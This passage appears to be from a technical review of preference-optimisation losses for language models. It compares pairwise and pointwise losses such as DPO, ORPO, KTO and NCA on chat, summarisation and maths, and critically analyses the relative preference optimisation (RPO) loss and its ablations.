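| NCA | 1.30 | 1.49 | 1.23 | 0.25 |
| Cal-DPO | 18 | 218 | 164 | pushes both up |
| ASFT | 1.42 | – | 1.47 | 0.10 |

Every pointwise loss with a figure in the equal-shift column rises when both responses become equally less likely. But KTO and NCA still fall on the displaced pair, because the drop in the rejected response lowers the loss more than the drop in the preferred one raises it. Scoring responses separately therefore doesn't rule out likelihood displacement. After displacement, though, all the pointwise losses push the preferred response up harder than they push the rejected one down, and Cal-DPO even pulls the rejected response back up towards its target.

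The practical advantage of absolute scoring is that it can use feedback on single responses. A chatbot's users may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but they rarely see two answers to the same question. KTO can learn from those clicks directly, whereas DPO would need someone to supply a second response and compare the two.

Developers discard information when they convert preference pairs for a pointwise loss, as happened with the binary Cringe loss. A pointwise loss also applies one standard to very different prompts. In a routine calculation, tokens may have typical probabilities of 0.9 in a correct solution and 0.7 in a wrong one, while in two poems they may have 0.3 in the preferred poem and 0.15 in the other. ORPO only requires the preferred response to stay ahead for each prompt. ASFT pushes the 0.7 down and the 0.3 up, even though the wrong solution's tokens are more predictable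 than the preferred poem's.

### The same training for eight losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether this difference matters when the losses are compared fairly. They trained the same SFT model with each of eight losses, using the same fixed preference pairs. To fit ORPO and ASFT into this setup, they replaced the likelihood term in both losses with a separate SFT stage and added a factor β that multiplies the log-odds.

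They tested the first change on Llama-3.1-8B, using UltraFeedback for both stages and the preferred responses as SFT examples. The versions trained directly from the base model could run for two epochs to keep the training budgets similar.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO from the base model, with likelihood term | 14.8 | 8.4 |
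| SFT, then ORPO with likelihood term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO without likelihood term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| ASFT from the base model, with likelihood term | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then ASFT with likelihood term | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT, then ASFT without likelihood term | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

ORPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, level with DPO's. The SFT stage alone can't explain the gain, because ORPO did slightly worse than before when it kept its likelihood term after SFT. ORPO's poor results against DPO in 2024 were therefore due more to its likelihood term than to how it compares responses.

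Adding β also helped, especially for ASFT. On summarisation, tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled gains with the 8-billion-parameter model were 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. A possible reason is that at β = 1, ASFT's gradient pushes the rejected response of the invented pair down only 18% as strongly as it pushes the preferred one up, so ASFT mostly imitates the preferred response even without the extra likelihood term. At β = 0.1, the figure is 74%.

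For the main comparison, the team trained each loss with at least six values of β and, in most cases, four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. They skipped the lowest rate for DPO and IPO on the Llama models, and used a single rate and a fixed ratio of γ to β for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

One task was summarising Reddit posts with Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-4o compared 500 summaries from each model with reference summaries. The other task was general chat, with Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For chat, SFT used about 208,000 conversations from UltraChat, and preference training about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

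### Where the pairwise losses lead

The table gives each loss's result at its best settings. The first four losses after SFT are pairwise and the last four are pointwise. "LC" is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and "WR" is the ordinary one.

| Loss | Summaries, 3B | Chat, 3B: LC | WR | Arena-Hard | Chat, 8B: LC | WR | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.6 | 5.02 | 3.21 | 1.4 | 10.27 | 5.44 | 2.6 |
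| DPO | 91.2 | 11.43 | 11.79 | 6.8 | 26.82 | 23.69 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.24 | 11.67 | 6.8 | 28.18 | 24.43 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.56 | 11.94 | 6.4 | 27.65 | 25.62 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.67 | 12.23 | 6.6 | 28.25 | 28.59 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.36 | 11.22 | 6.0 | 23.15 | 19.03 | 17.3 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.33 | 11.02 | 5.1 | 23.21 | 18.67 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.62 | 10.15 | 4.8 | 23.19 | 18.85 | 15.2 |
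| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.63 | 9.21 | 5.1 | 20.82 | 16.34 | 13.5 |

On summarisation, the seven losses other than ASFT each won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and a pointwise loss scored highest. With 500 summaries, the sampling error is about 1.3 points, so the differences among the seven are little evidence that one is better than another.

On chat with the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on all three measures. The average lead was 5.1 points in length-controlled win rate, 7.4 in ordinary win rate and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. The pairwise group also led by 0.25 points out of 10 on MT-Bench, which used a different judge, Kimi K2.5, and it led on every metric with Mistral-7B. But individual losses can be close, and DPO's 1.7-point lead over APO-Zero on Arena-Hard is within sampling error.

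No method in the pairwise group is clearly the best. The four length-controlled win rates at 8 billion parameters lie within 1.5 points of each other, each with a standard error of about 0.8. ORPO's larger lead in ordinary win rate mostly disappears after correcting for length.

In the 3-billion-parameter chat results, the pairwise group led by 1.5 points on ordinary win rate and 1.4 on Arena-Hard, but by only 0.5 on length-controlled win rate and 0.01 on MT-Bench.

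Gorbatovski and colleagues checked these leads with a permutation test. Eight losses can form two groups of four in 70 ways, and the test counts how many of those divisions give the first group a lead at least as large as the real one. All four leads at 8 billion parameters have p = 0.014, or one in 70, the smallest value the test can produce, because no other division gave the first group as large a lead. The p-value does not measure the size of the lead, so the 1.4-point lead on Arena-Hard at 3 billion parameters has the same p-value as the 7.4-point lead at 8 billion. The four results are also not independent, since they come from the same trained models and two of them use the same AlpacaEval answers.

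The team also averaged the results from the three best settings for each loss, to check that the leads didn't depend on one lucky setting. At 8 billion parameters, ORPO's length-controlled win rate dropped from 28.3% to 25.7%, but every pairwise average was still above the highest pointwise average, 22.8%.

At 8 billion parameters, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest learning rate in the search, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest. A wider search might have improved the results of all five, so there is some doubt about how they compare.

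The best settings were far from the usual defaults. DPO's best β was 0.05 for summarisation and only 0.003 for chat with the larger model, compared with the customary 0.1. SFT on only 5% to 10% of UltraChat was enough for most losses to reach at least 95% of their score with the full dataset, but none did as well when training started from the base model.

### The same scores on mathematics

A program can mark answers to mathematics problems, so no judge model is needed. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks, from school problems to competition questions.

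At 7 billion parameters, the pairwise losses averaged between 28.9% and 30.2%, overlapping with the pointwise losses, which averaged between 28.4% and 29.4%. At 14 billion, the pairwise losses all averaged higher, at 31.5% to 32.8%, than the pointwise losses, at 30.8% to 31.0%. The gap appeared on the harder benchmarks, but on GSM8K's school maths problems, Cal-DPO scored 87.6%, slightly above DPO's 87.3%.

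DPO and NCA differ in more than whether the loss is pairwise. A cleaner test keeps the score fixed and changes only how the loss uses it. The team ran this test with ORPO's log-odds, AlphaPO's score, and a score based on the forward KL divergence, $-\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. Earlier work had found that this last score did worse than DPO's.

| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
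|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version did better in all six comparisons, and its lead was larger at 14 billion parameters. This is the best evidence that comparing two responses helps. But a bad score can do more harm than using a pointwise loss. At 14 billion parameters, the pairwise loss with the forward-KL score did worse than the pointwise losses NCA, APO-Zero, Cal-DPO and ASFT.

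### Capacity spent on the prompt

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between prompts. Suppose a model gives the two responses to one prompt scores of 5 and 3, and those to another prompt scores of 1 and −1. A pairwise loss treats the two cases identically. A pointwise loss with its threshold at zero pushes the 3 below zero, which trains the model to remove the first prompt's general advantage. A small model may do this and learn less about which response is better.

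For any pairwise loss, the gradients with respect to all the scores for a prompt sum to zero, so the loss doesn't push all the scores up or down together. For ASFT, the sum for one pair is $\sigma(s_w) + \sigma(s_l) - 1$, where the scores are log-odds multiplied by β (omitting the factor of β outside the sum). This is zero only when the two probabilities add up to one.

To test the idea, the team trained tiny networks on artificial data. Each prompt was a number between 0 and 1, and each of its two responses had a quality score. For prompts below 0.5, the team could add 0.9 to both scores, which left their order unchanged. The network took the prompt and one response's quality score as input, and had to output a higher score for the better response than for the worse one. The results are averages over 1,000 runs.

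Without the added shift, pairwise and pointwise losses were equally accurate. With the shift, the outcome depended on the size of the network. The differences were within the noise with one hidden unit, the pairwise losses did clearly better with three, and all the losses did well with more than four. The pointwise losses also removed more of the difference between prompts, as the explanation predicts.

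The team sees the same three stages in its language models. On this reading, the 3-billion-parameter model is too small for the chat data, the losses differ at 8 billion parameters, and summarisation is easy enough for any of the losses to succeed. The team also measured how much of the variation in the trained models' scores came from differences between prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter chat models, this share was higher after pairwise training, as expected, but the results for the other two settings were mixed.

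The artificial task makes the mechanism plausible without showing that it causes the gap in language models. The task was designed so that the shift between prompts was the main obstacle, since a network that output its input score unchanged would rank every pair correctly. Matching language models to network sizes after seeing the results also leaves room to choose matches that fit the explanation. A stronger test would be to train a much larger model on the same chat data. If the explanation is right, the gap should close again.

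The best settings raise a further difficulty for this explanation. When β is very small, each log-ratio loss is nearly linear, and a linear pointwise loss pushes the two responses equally in opposite directions, as a pairwise loss does. NCA's best β for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.0003. If training had moved a pair's log-ratios to −50 and −100, NCA would push the preferred response up only 4% harder than it pushed the rejected one down. At −500 and −1,000, the difference would be 44%. The explanation therefore works for NCA only if log-ratios move by hundreds, or if a small imbalance adds up over many updates.

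### Where KTO fits

The comparison leaves out KTO, the pointwise loss with the strongest practical case. APO-Zero is the closest substitute because it is KTO with a baseline of zero. KTO's moving baseline can offset a drift shared by the whole batch, but it doesn't adjust to each prompt, so it shouldn't remove the weakness that Gorbatovski and colleagues describe.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) tests KTO on two models with 3 billion parameters. On SmolLM-3B, KTO's average score over eight categories, including mathematics, coding and writing, was 4.70, the same as DPO's and slightly below the model's 4.84 before training. On Llama-3.2-3B, KTO scored 6.31, DPO 6.45 and SimPO 6.62. These small gaps at this model size agree with Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat results. But ORPO scored only 2.12 on the same Llama model, against 6.33 before training.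 That looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the loss, so the rest of the ranking may also be unreliable.

Gorbatovski and colleagues' conclusions apply to fixed datasets of preference pairs, and their chat results rely on judge models. These datasets suit pairwise losses because every response is already paired with another, so the main advantage of pointwise losses, that they can learn from unpaired responses, doesn't help. The conclusions may not carry over to a developer with 10,000 pairs and a million thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, since DPO would have to ignore the clicks.

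## Relative preference optimisation: comparing responses to different prompts

Relative preference optimisation (RPO) can compare a preferred response to one prompt with a rejected response to another. It can therefore learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, even when they come from different conversations. *Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method partly because pairs of responses to the same prompt are expensive to collect, and partly because people also learn by contrasting answers to similar questions. Other methods share the abbreviation RPO, including reward-aware and regularised preference optimisation.

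### A matrix of comparisons

RPO compares every preferred response in a batch with every rejected one, even when the two answer different prompts. With $M$ preferred and $N$ rejected responses, these comparisons form an $M \times N$ table, which Yin and colleagues call the contrast matrix. If the data are paired, the matrix is square and DPO's comparisons lie on its diagonal.

Write $u_{w,i}$ for the log-ratio of preferred response $i$ to the reference model, and $u_{l,j}$ for that of rejected response $j$. The loss is

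$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = -\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\omega_{ij}\,\beta\,[u_{w,i}-u_{l,j}]\big), \qquad \omega_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}}$$

The weight $\omega_{ij}$ depends on how similar the two prompts are. A small separate model turns each prompt into a vector, called an embedding, and $d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between the two embeddings. This distance is 0 for identical prompts and 1 for embeddings at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight falls with distance, and the weights in each row add up to one.

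The paper's equation for the loss writes the distance between prompts as "cos". If this is read as an ordinary cosine, which is largest for similar prompts, the formula gives the least similar prompts the most weight. The paper's code uses the intended distance, one minus the cosine. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024), the same group's extension of the method to image models, repeats the ambiguous formula.

Yin and colleagues also tried two schemes that ignore similarity. Uniform weighting gives every comparison a weight of $1/N$. Diagonal weighting gives the prompt's own pair a share $\alpha$ and divides the rest equally among the other comparisons in the row.

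### How much weight unrelated prompts keep

The main experiments used $\tau = 0.5$ for paired data and built each matrix from the eight pairs on one GPU. Suppose the other seven prompts in a batch are unrelated to the first, at a distance of 1. Each has an unnormalised weight of $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, compared with 1 for the prompt's own pair, so the own pair gets

$$\omega_{ii} = \frac{1}{1 + 7 \times 0.135} \approx 0.51$$

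and each of the others gets 0.07. Together, the seven unrelated comparisons keep 49% of the weight.

If one of the seven other prompts is related, at a distance of 0.3, it gets a weight of 0.23. The weight of the original prompt's own pair falls to 0.42, and the six unrelated prompts still have 0.34 between them. But the main dialogue dataset, HH-RLHF, has about 170,000 conversations, so eight drawn at random probably include few closely related prompts.

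The normalisation matters even more for unpaired data, where the batch usually contains no rejected response to the same prompt as a given preferred response. If all eight rejected responses answer unrelated prompts, each gets a weight of 1/8 at any temperature. The weights can favour the most similar prompts, but their total stays at 1 even when none of the prompts is similar.

### What a cross-prompt comparison changes

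Yin and colleagues illustrate the method with two prompts, one asking for an explanation of photosynthesis and the other about the importance of sunlight to plants. An answer that people rejected for the second, they explain, also counts as less suitable for the first. The loss does something narrower. The gradient of one comparison is

$$-\,\omega_{ij}\beta\,\sigma\big(-\omega_{ij}\beta\,[u_{w,i}-u_{l,j}]\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)-\nabla\log\pi(y_{l,j}\mid x_j)\big]$$

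RPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer about sunlight as a response to the sunlight prompt. The loss never computes that answer's probability as a response to the photosynthesis prompt. With paired data, RPO therefore raises and lowers the probabilities of the same responses, for the same prompts, as DPO does. The extra comparisons only affect how much it raises or lowers each one.

At the start of training, the gradient of relative preference optimisation for the batch of eight unrelated prompts points in the same direction as DPO's, because every log-ratio is zero and every row and column of weights adds up to one. It is eight times smaller, but RMSprop, the optimiser Yin and colleagues used, largely removes differences of scale.

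The losses diverge as the margins grow, because the weight is inside the logistic function and multiplies β. A comparison with a weight of 0.07 has an effective β of 0.007, so its push weakens very slowly. The table shows the push on a preferred response relative to its initial strength, assuming all comparisons in the batch of eight have the same log-ratio margin.

| Margin | DPO, β = 0.1 | RPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.025 | Share of RPO's push from other prompts |
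|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 49% |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 63% |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 78% |

In this batch, RPO at β = 0.1 behaves much like DPO at β = 0.025. Any experiment that compares the two at the same nominal β therefore gives RPO a lower effective β than DPO.

The last column shows that the unrelated comparisons supply most of the gradient once the model has learnt the related ones, which is contrary to the purpose of the weights. Putting the weight in front of the logarithm would avoid this, because the share from other prompts would then stay at 49% as long as the margins were equal.

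### The part of the reward that no longer cancels

DPO can ignore the partition function $Z(x)$ because both responses answer the same prompt. For two prompts, subtracting one reward from the other leaves an extra term:

$$r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_j,y_{l,j}) = \beta\,(u_{w,i}-u_{l,j}) + \beta\,\big(\log Z(x_i)-\log Z(x_j)\big)$$

RPO drops the second part. Its size depends on how well the reference model handles each prompt, because

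$$\beta \log Z(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

lies between the average reward of the reference model's answers and the highest reward among them.

For example, suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference model answers an easy prompt correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.99 for the easy prompt and 0.54 for the hard one. RPO ignores the difference of 0.45, which is nearly half the reward gap between a correct answer and a wrong one. Under the optimal policy, the correct easy answer's log-ratio should exceed the wrong hard answer's by 5.5, and the correct hard answer's should exceed the wrong easy answer's by 14.5. The reward gap is 1 in both comparisons, so RPO has no basis for treating them differently.

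The paper's appendix discusses this problem but mistakenly puts $e^{Z(x)}$ inside the logarithm instead of $Z(x)$. The extra term then becomes $\beta\,(Z(x_i)-Z(x_j))$, which would be about 1,960 in the example instead of 0.45.

Yin and colleagues argue that the term hardly matters. Similar prompts should have similar values of $Z(x)$, and dissimilar prompts get a small weight, which shrinks the term. But the weight multiplies the whole comparison:

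$$\omega_{ij}\,\beta\,\big[(u_{w,i}-u_{l,j}) + (\log Z(x_i)-\log Z(x_j))\big]$$

If the log-ratios differ by 10 and the values of $\log Z$ by −15, the preferred response has the lower reward at any weight. A small weight reduces the comparison's influence on training without making it more accurate, and the many small weights in a batch add up to about half the total. Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar values of $Z(x)$ either. "What is 7 × 8?" and "What is 7,391 × 8,264?" have nearly the same embedding, but the first may be trivial for a language model and the second very hard. Yin and colleagues list the assumption of a constant $Z(x)$ as a limitation and suggest estimating $Z(x)$ with a neural network.

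The loss can be read more charitably. Labels on pairs with the same prompt don't determine the reward's zero point for that prompt, so we can choose it to make $Z(x) = 1$ for every prompt. The extra term then vanishes, and a reward of zero corresponds roughly to the reference model's level on that prompt. The loss still relies on the assumption that a preferred answer exceeds the reference model's level on its prompt by more than a rejected answer exceeds that level on its own prompt. This assumption fails when both answers to one prompt are poor and both answers to another are good.

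### When the preferred response is not the better one

The photosynthesis example depends on a poor answer to one prompt also being a poor answer to a similar one. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common exception. A prompt asks for an answer in Chinese with exactly two bullet points, and the model writes a fluent, accurate answer with three. The answer should be rejected for that prompt, but it would be correct for one asking for three. The two prompts differ by one word, so RPO would give a comparison between them nearly as much weight as a comparison between two responses to the same prompt.

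The loss lowers the probability of the three-bullet answer only under the prompt where it is wrong, so any harm under other prompts must come through the network's shared weights. DPO carries the same risk. Wang and colleagues reduce it by writing a new prompt that the failed answer satisfies and adding a pair in which that answer wins. They added 282 such pairs to 1,443 ordinary ones and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with standard DPO. On held-out examples, this raised the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly under the new prompts from 6.8% to 62.3%, without hurting its rankings under the original ones. The model had to learn which prompt an answer suits, which it can't learn from a weight based on prompt similarity.

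RPO assumes that a preferred answer to one prompt suits that prompt better than a rejected answer to another prompt suits its own. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected labels that test this. They took Reddit summaries and helpfulness dialogues, paired each prompt and its response with another chosen at random, and asked people and ChatGPT which response suited its own prompt better. When one response had won its original comparison and the other had lost, annotators did not prefer the earlier winner 48% of the time. They preferred the earlier loser in 19% of cases and called a tie in 28%.

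The rule is better than these figures first suggest, because the earlier winner won about 73% of the comparisons with a clear verdict, and people often disagree about cross-prompt comparisons anyway. Two annotators gave the same verdict on 62% of these comparisons for summaries and 69% for dialogues, against 69% and 70% for ordinary pairs. Bansal and colleagues matched prompts at random, which is a fair model of most comparisons in a batch of eight. They expect comparisons to be harder when prompts are very different, which supports giving similar prompts more weight.

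### Moving both responses to a prompt together

In DPO, the upward push on a preferred response always equals the downward push on its rejected partner. In RPO, the upward push on a preferred response is a sum along its row of the matrix, and the downward push on a rejected response is a sum down its column. The weights in each row add up to one, but those in a column may not.

Suppose one prompt is at a distance of 0.65 from each of the other seven, which are all at a distance of 1 from each other. The weights in its column add up to 1.26, so at the start of training the loss pushes this prompt's rejected response down 26% harder than it pushes the preferred one up, only because the prompt resembles the others.

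Differences in score between prompts have a similar effect. If both log-ratios for one prompt are 50 above all the others in a batch of eight unrelated prompts, the loss pushes that prompt's rejected response down 18% harder than it pushes the preferred one up. RPO therefore tends to remove differences between prompts, as pointwise losses do. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the pointwise losses' weaker results on chat to this tendency.

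Like a pairwise loss, the RPO loss stays the same if every log-ratio in the batch falls by the same amount, so it gives no direct protection against likelihood displacement.

### The ablations and a missing control

Yin and colleagues compared the weighting schemes by training Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF with each one. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the preferred responses in the test set. The table combines this experiment with a second one that varied the number of pairs on each GPU. For embedding weights, the weight on the prompt's own pair is calculated as if all other prompts were unrelated.

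| Weighting | Pairs per GPU | Weight on own pair | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8 | 1 | 72.26 |
| Embedding | 2 | 0.88 | 71.48 |
| Diagonal, α = 0.8 | 8 | 0.80 | 69.92 |
| Embedding | 4 | 0.71 | 74.60 |
| Embedding | 6 | 0.60 | 74.61 |
| Embedding | 8 | 0.51 | 78.52 |
| Uniform | 8 | 0.13 | 68.36 |
| Embedding, unpaired data, τ = 0.75 | 8 | – | 75.00 |

Each win rate is based on 256 test prompts, according to the appendix, so the standard error is about 2.7 points near a win rate of 75% and 3.1 near 50%. RPO's best win rate is 6.3 points (16 prompts) higher than DPO's, and the standard error of that difference is about 3.8 points. Using the same prompts for both models may make the comparison more precise, but we can't tell by how much from the published totals. Uniform weighting scores 3.9 points below DPO, a difference no larger than its standard error, so this is weak evidence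 that comparing responses to unrelated prompts does harm. The 10.2-point gap between embedding and uniform weighting is harder to attribute to chance.

Yin and colleagues conclude that only comparisons between related prompts are useful. But if most batches contain no closely related prompts, the embedding weights are nearly the same as diagonal weights with $\alpha = 0.5$, and they report a diagonal run only with $\alpha = 0.8$. The gain might come from giving each prompt's own pair of responses about half the weight, whatever the other prompts are about. Shuffling the embeddings among the prompts would test this, because it would keep the sizes of the weights but remove their connection with meaning.

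The unpaired result raises the same doubt. The weights in that run should be close to uniform most of the time, yet it scored 6.6 points higher than uniform weighting. Either the batches contained more related prompts than random sampling would usually produce, or chance and other differences between the runs can produce gaps of this size.

The larger batches also gave each preferred response more comparisons, and Yin and colleagues attribute the upward trend to this. But a larger batch also lowers the weight of each preferred response's own pair, and therefore the effective β. The middle two results, 74.60% and 74.61%, both correspond to 191 wins out of 256.

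The effective β is the most obvious alternative explanation. Yin and colleagues used β = 0.1 for every method and tested only higher values in their appendix.

| β | RPO | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78.52 | 72.26 | 61.13 |
| 0.5 | 68.36 | 64.85 | 65.23 |
| 0.8 | 63.67 | 58.59 | 63.28 |

DPO did better at lower values of β, but the lowest value tried was 0.1. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' larger chat model, DPO did best at 0.003. If RPO's effective β is about a quarter of its nominal β, RPO at 0.5 should perform roughly like DPO at 0.125. RPO scored 68.4% at 0.5, which is within sampling error of DPO's 72.3% at 0.1.

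Uniform weighting could have shown whether a lower β is enough, but its effective β is uncertain. By the equation, each weight is 1/8 and the effective β is 0.0125, so the low score of uniform weighting would suggest that a lower β is not enough. But the paper's code gives every comparison a weight of 1 when it receives no embeddings, which leaves the effective β at 0.1. Running ordinary DPO at β = 0.025 would be a more direct test and would take little compute.

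Two other checks suggest that the 6.3-point lead, which came from greedy decoding, is on the high side. When Yin and colleagues sampled answers at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7, RPO led DPO by 1.8 and 2.7 points. They also trained LLaMA2-7B with three embedding models, each at τ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The nine win rates ranged from 65.2% to 68.8%, a difference of nine prompts, so neither τ nor the embedding model clearly mattered. Yin and colleagues describe a consistent preference for moderate values of τ, but the average win rates for the three values were 67.3%, 67.3% and 66.3%. All nine runs beat DPO's 63.7% on that model, by 3.3 points on average.

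A last variant computed similarity from the prompt and response together. It raised the dialogue win rate to 80.9% but lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 result from 38.9% to 35.5%, and Yin and colleagues kept the version based on prompts alone.

### RPO against the other losses

The main comparison covered three models on HH-RLHF and one on the Reddit summaries. The last column gives AlpacaEval 2.0 results for the Mistral model trained on HH-RLHF.

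| Method | Dialogue, LLaMA2-7B | Dialogue, LLaMA2-13B | Dialogue, Mistral-7B | Summaries, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.90 | 48.05 | 48.24 | 28.52 | 13.68 |
| PPO | 50.39 | 51.95 | 58.98 | 39.84 | 15.00 |
| IPO | 53.91 | 46.48 | 63.48 | 33.98 | 21.62 |
| DPO | 63.67 | 63.28 | 72.26 | 48.83 | 30.84 |
| KTO | 67.78 | 71.48 | 61.13 | 39.45 | 15.06 |
| RPO, unpaired | 61.33 | 70.31 | 75.00 | 50.39 | 31.24 |
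| RPO, paired | 68.75 | 72.66 | 78.52 | 50.00 | 38.88 |

Paired RPO beat DPO in every column. Its lead on summarisation is only three summaries out of 256, and its 5.1-point lead on LLaMA2-7B is about 1.2 standard errors. The 9.4-point lead on LLaMA2-13B and the 8-point lead on AlpacaEval are stronger evidence, at 2.3 and 3.4 standard errors. Together, the results make it likely that RPO really did outperform this version of DPO, with β fixed at 0.1, but we can't tell from them how much of the lead would remain if DPO had used a better β.

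The AlpacaEval figures look high next to other work. Meng and colleagues' SFT version of Mistral-7B had a win rate of 12.5%, not corrected for answer length, after DPO on UltraFeedback, while Yin and colleagues report 30.8% after DPO on an older dialogue dataset. The two teams may have used different judge settings or baselines, so the figures in this column are best compared only with each other. Yin and colleagues don't mention any correction for answer length.

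KTO's results vary widely between models. It beat DPO by 8.2 points on LLaMA2-13B but lost to it by 11.1 on Mistral-7B, where its AlpacaEval score was barely above that of SFT. On the two LLaMA models, paired RPO leads KTO by about 1 point, or three prompts. RPO is therefore level with KTO, its best rival on LLaMA, and ahead of its best rival on Mistral, which is a different loss.

Shared settings may explain part of KTO's swing. All methods apparently used the same learning rate and β = 0.1, and KTO on Mistral improved by 4.1 points when β rose to 0.5. These settings may have hurt IPO more. Tang and colleagues found that IPO's best β on summaries was around 0.5 when they knew the true preferences, and here, at 0.1, IPO did worse than SFT on LLaMA2-13B. RPO, by contrast, had a temperature to tune. Its win rate of 68.75% for LLaMA2-7B in the main table is the highest of the nine results in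 the temperature experiment, which used the same test set.

Unpaired RPO did worse than DPO on LLaMA2-7B and better in the other four columns, though its lead on AlpacaEval was only 0.4 points. This is encouraging for a method that doesn't need pairs. But Yin and colleagues made their unpaired data by splitting and shuffling ordinary pairs, so every prompt still had one good and one bad response in the dataset. In feedback from real users, some prompts would have only good responses and others only bad ones, so differences between prompts, including those in $Z(x)$, would matter more.

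### Cross-prompt comparisons with their own labels

Searches for this topic found no test of RPO by another group. The closest evidence comes from work in which someone judges each cross-prompt comparison directly, instead of inferring the result from two separate labels.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give a reason to expect such labels to be useful. Annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality, and responses to different prompts usually differ more than two samples from one model for the same prompt do. In one of their examples, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies between prompts as much as response quality varies within a prompt, the formula behind that figure gives 72.5% for cross-prompt pairs.

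Reward models were trained on 40,000 comparisons labelled by an existing reward model, then tested on how well they picked the best of 500 responses. Cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was large when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and mostly disappeared when the two were the best and worst of ten.

This evidence only partly supports RPO. The annotator in these experiments scored all prompts on one scale, which made its cross-prompt labels meaningful. A reward model can also learn that every response to one prompt should score higher than every response to another. A policy can't express this through its log-ratios because its probabilities for each prompt must add up to one, and this constraint also causes the $Z(x)$ problem.

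Bansal and colleagues trained policies on such labels with a loss they call joint preference optimisation (JPO). It resembles DPO, except that each score is the log-ratio of the prompt and response together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x_i,y_{w,i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_i,y_{w,i})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x_j,y_{l,j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_j,y_{l,j})}\right)$$

If both prompts are the same, their probabilities cancel and the loss reduces to the DPO loss. If they differ, the model can lower the loss by making one prompt more likely than the other. This extra freedom could offset some of the difference in $\log Z$, although Bansal and colleagues introduced it for another reason.

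With Mistral-7B, JPO won 72.9% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 67.7% for DPO and 71.4% for KTO, but it had about twice as many labels as DPO. With as many labels as DPO, half of them cross-prompt, JPO won 71.9%, and with cross-prompt labels alone it won 71.7%. The differences are suggestive at best, because ChatGPT both supplied the training labels and judged the results, and the test used 500 prompts. Even so, labelled comparisons between unrelated posts trained the model about as well as ordinary pairs did.

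One of their experiments resembles RPO. For AlpacaEval 2.0, without collecting new labels, they paired preferred responses in UltraFeedback with rejected responses to other prompts, assuming, as RPO does, that the preferred response was better. Training on these pairs with JPO gave a length-controlled win rate 1.8 points higher than DPO's, but with 805 prompts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

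## How the training data decides which loss does better

Changing the training data can change which preference loss does better, although some rankings stay the same. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, SimPO beat DPO whether the responses came from other models or from the model being trained. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the order of DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF changed between models. The starting model varied in both cases, so neither result isolates the effect of the data. Experiments that keep one loss, nearly always DPO, and change one part of the preference pairs show more clearly how much the data matters.

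### Rejected responses from smaller models

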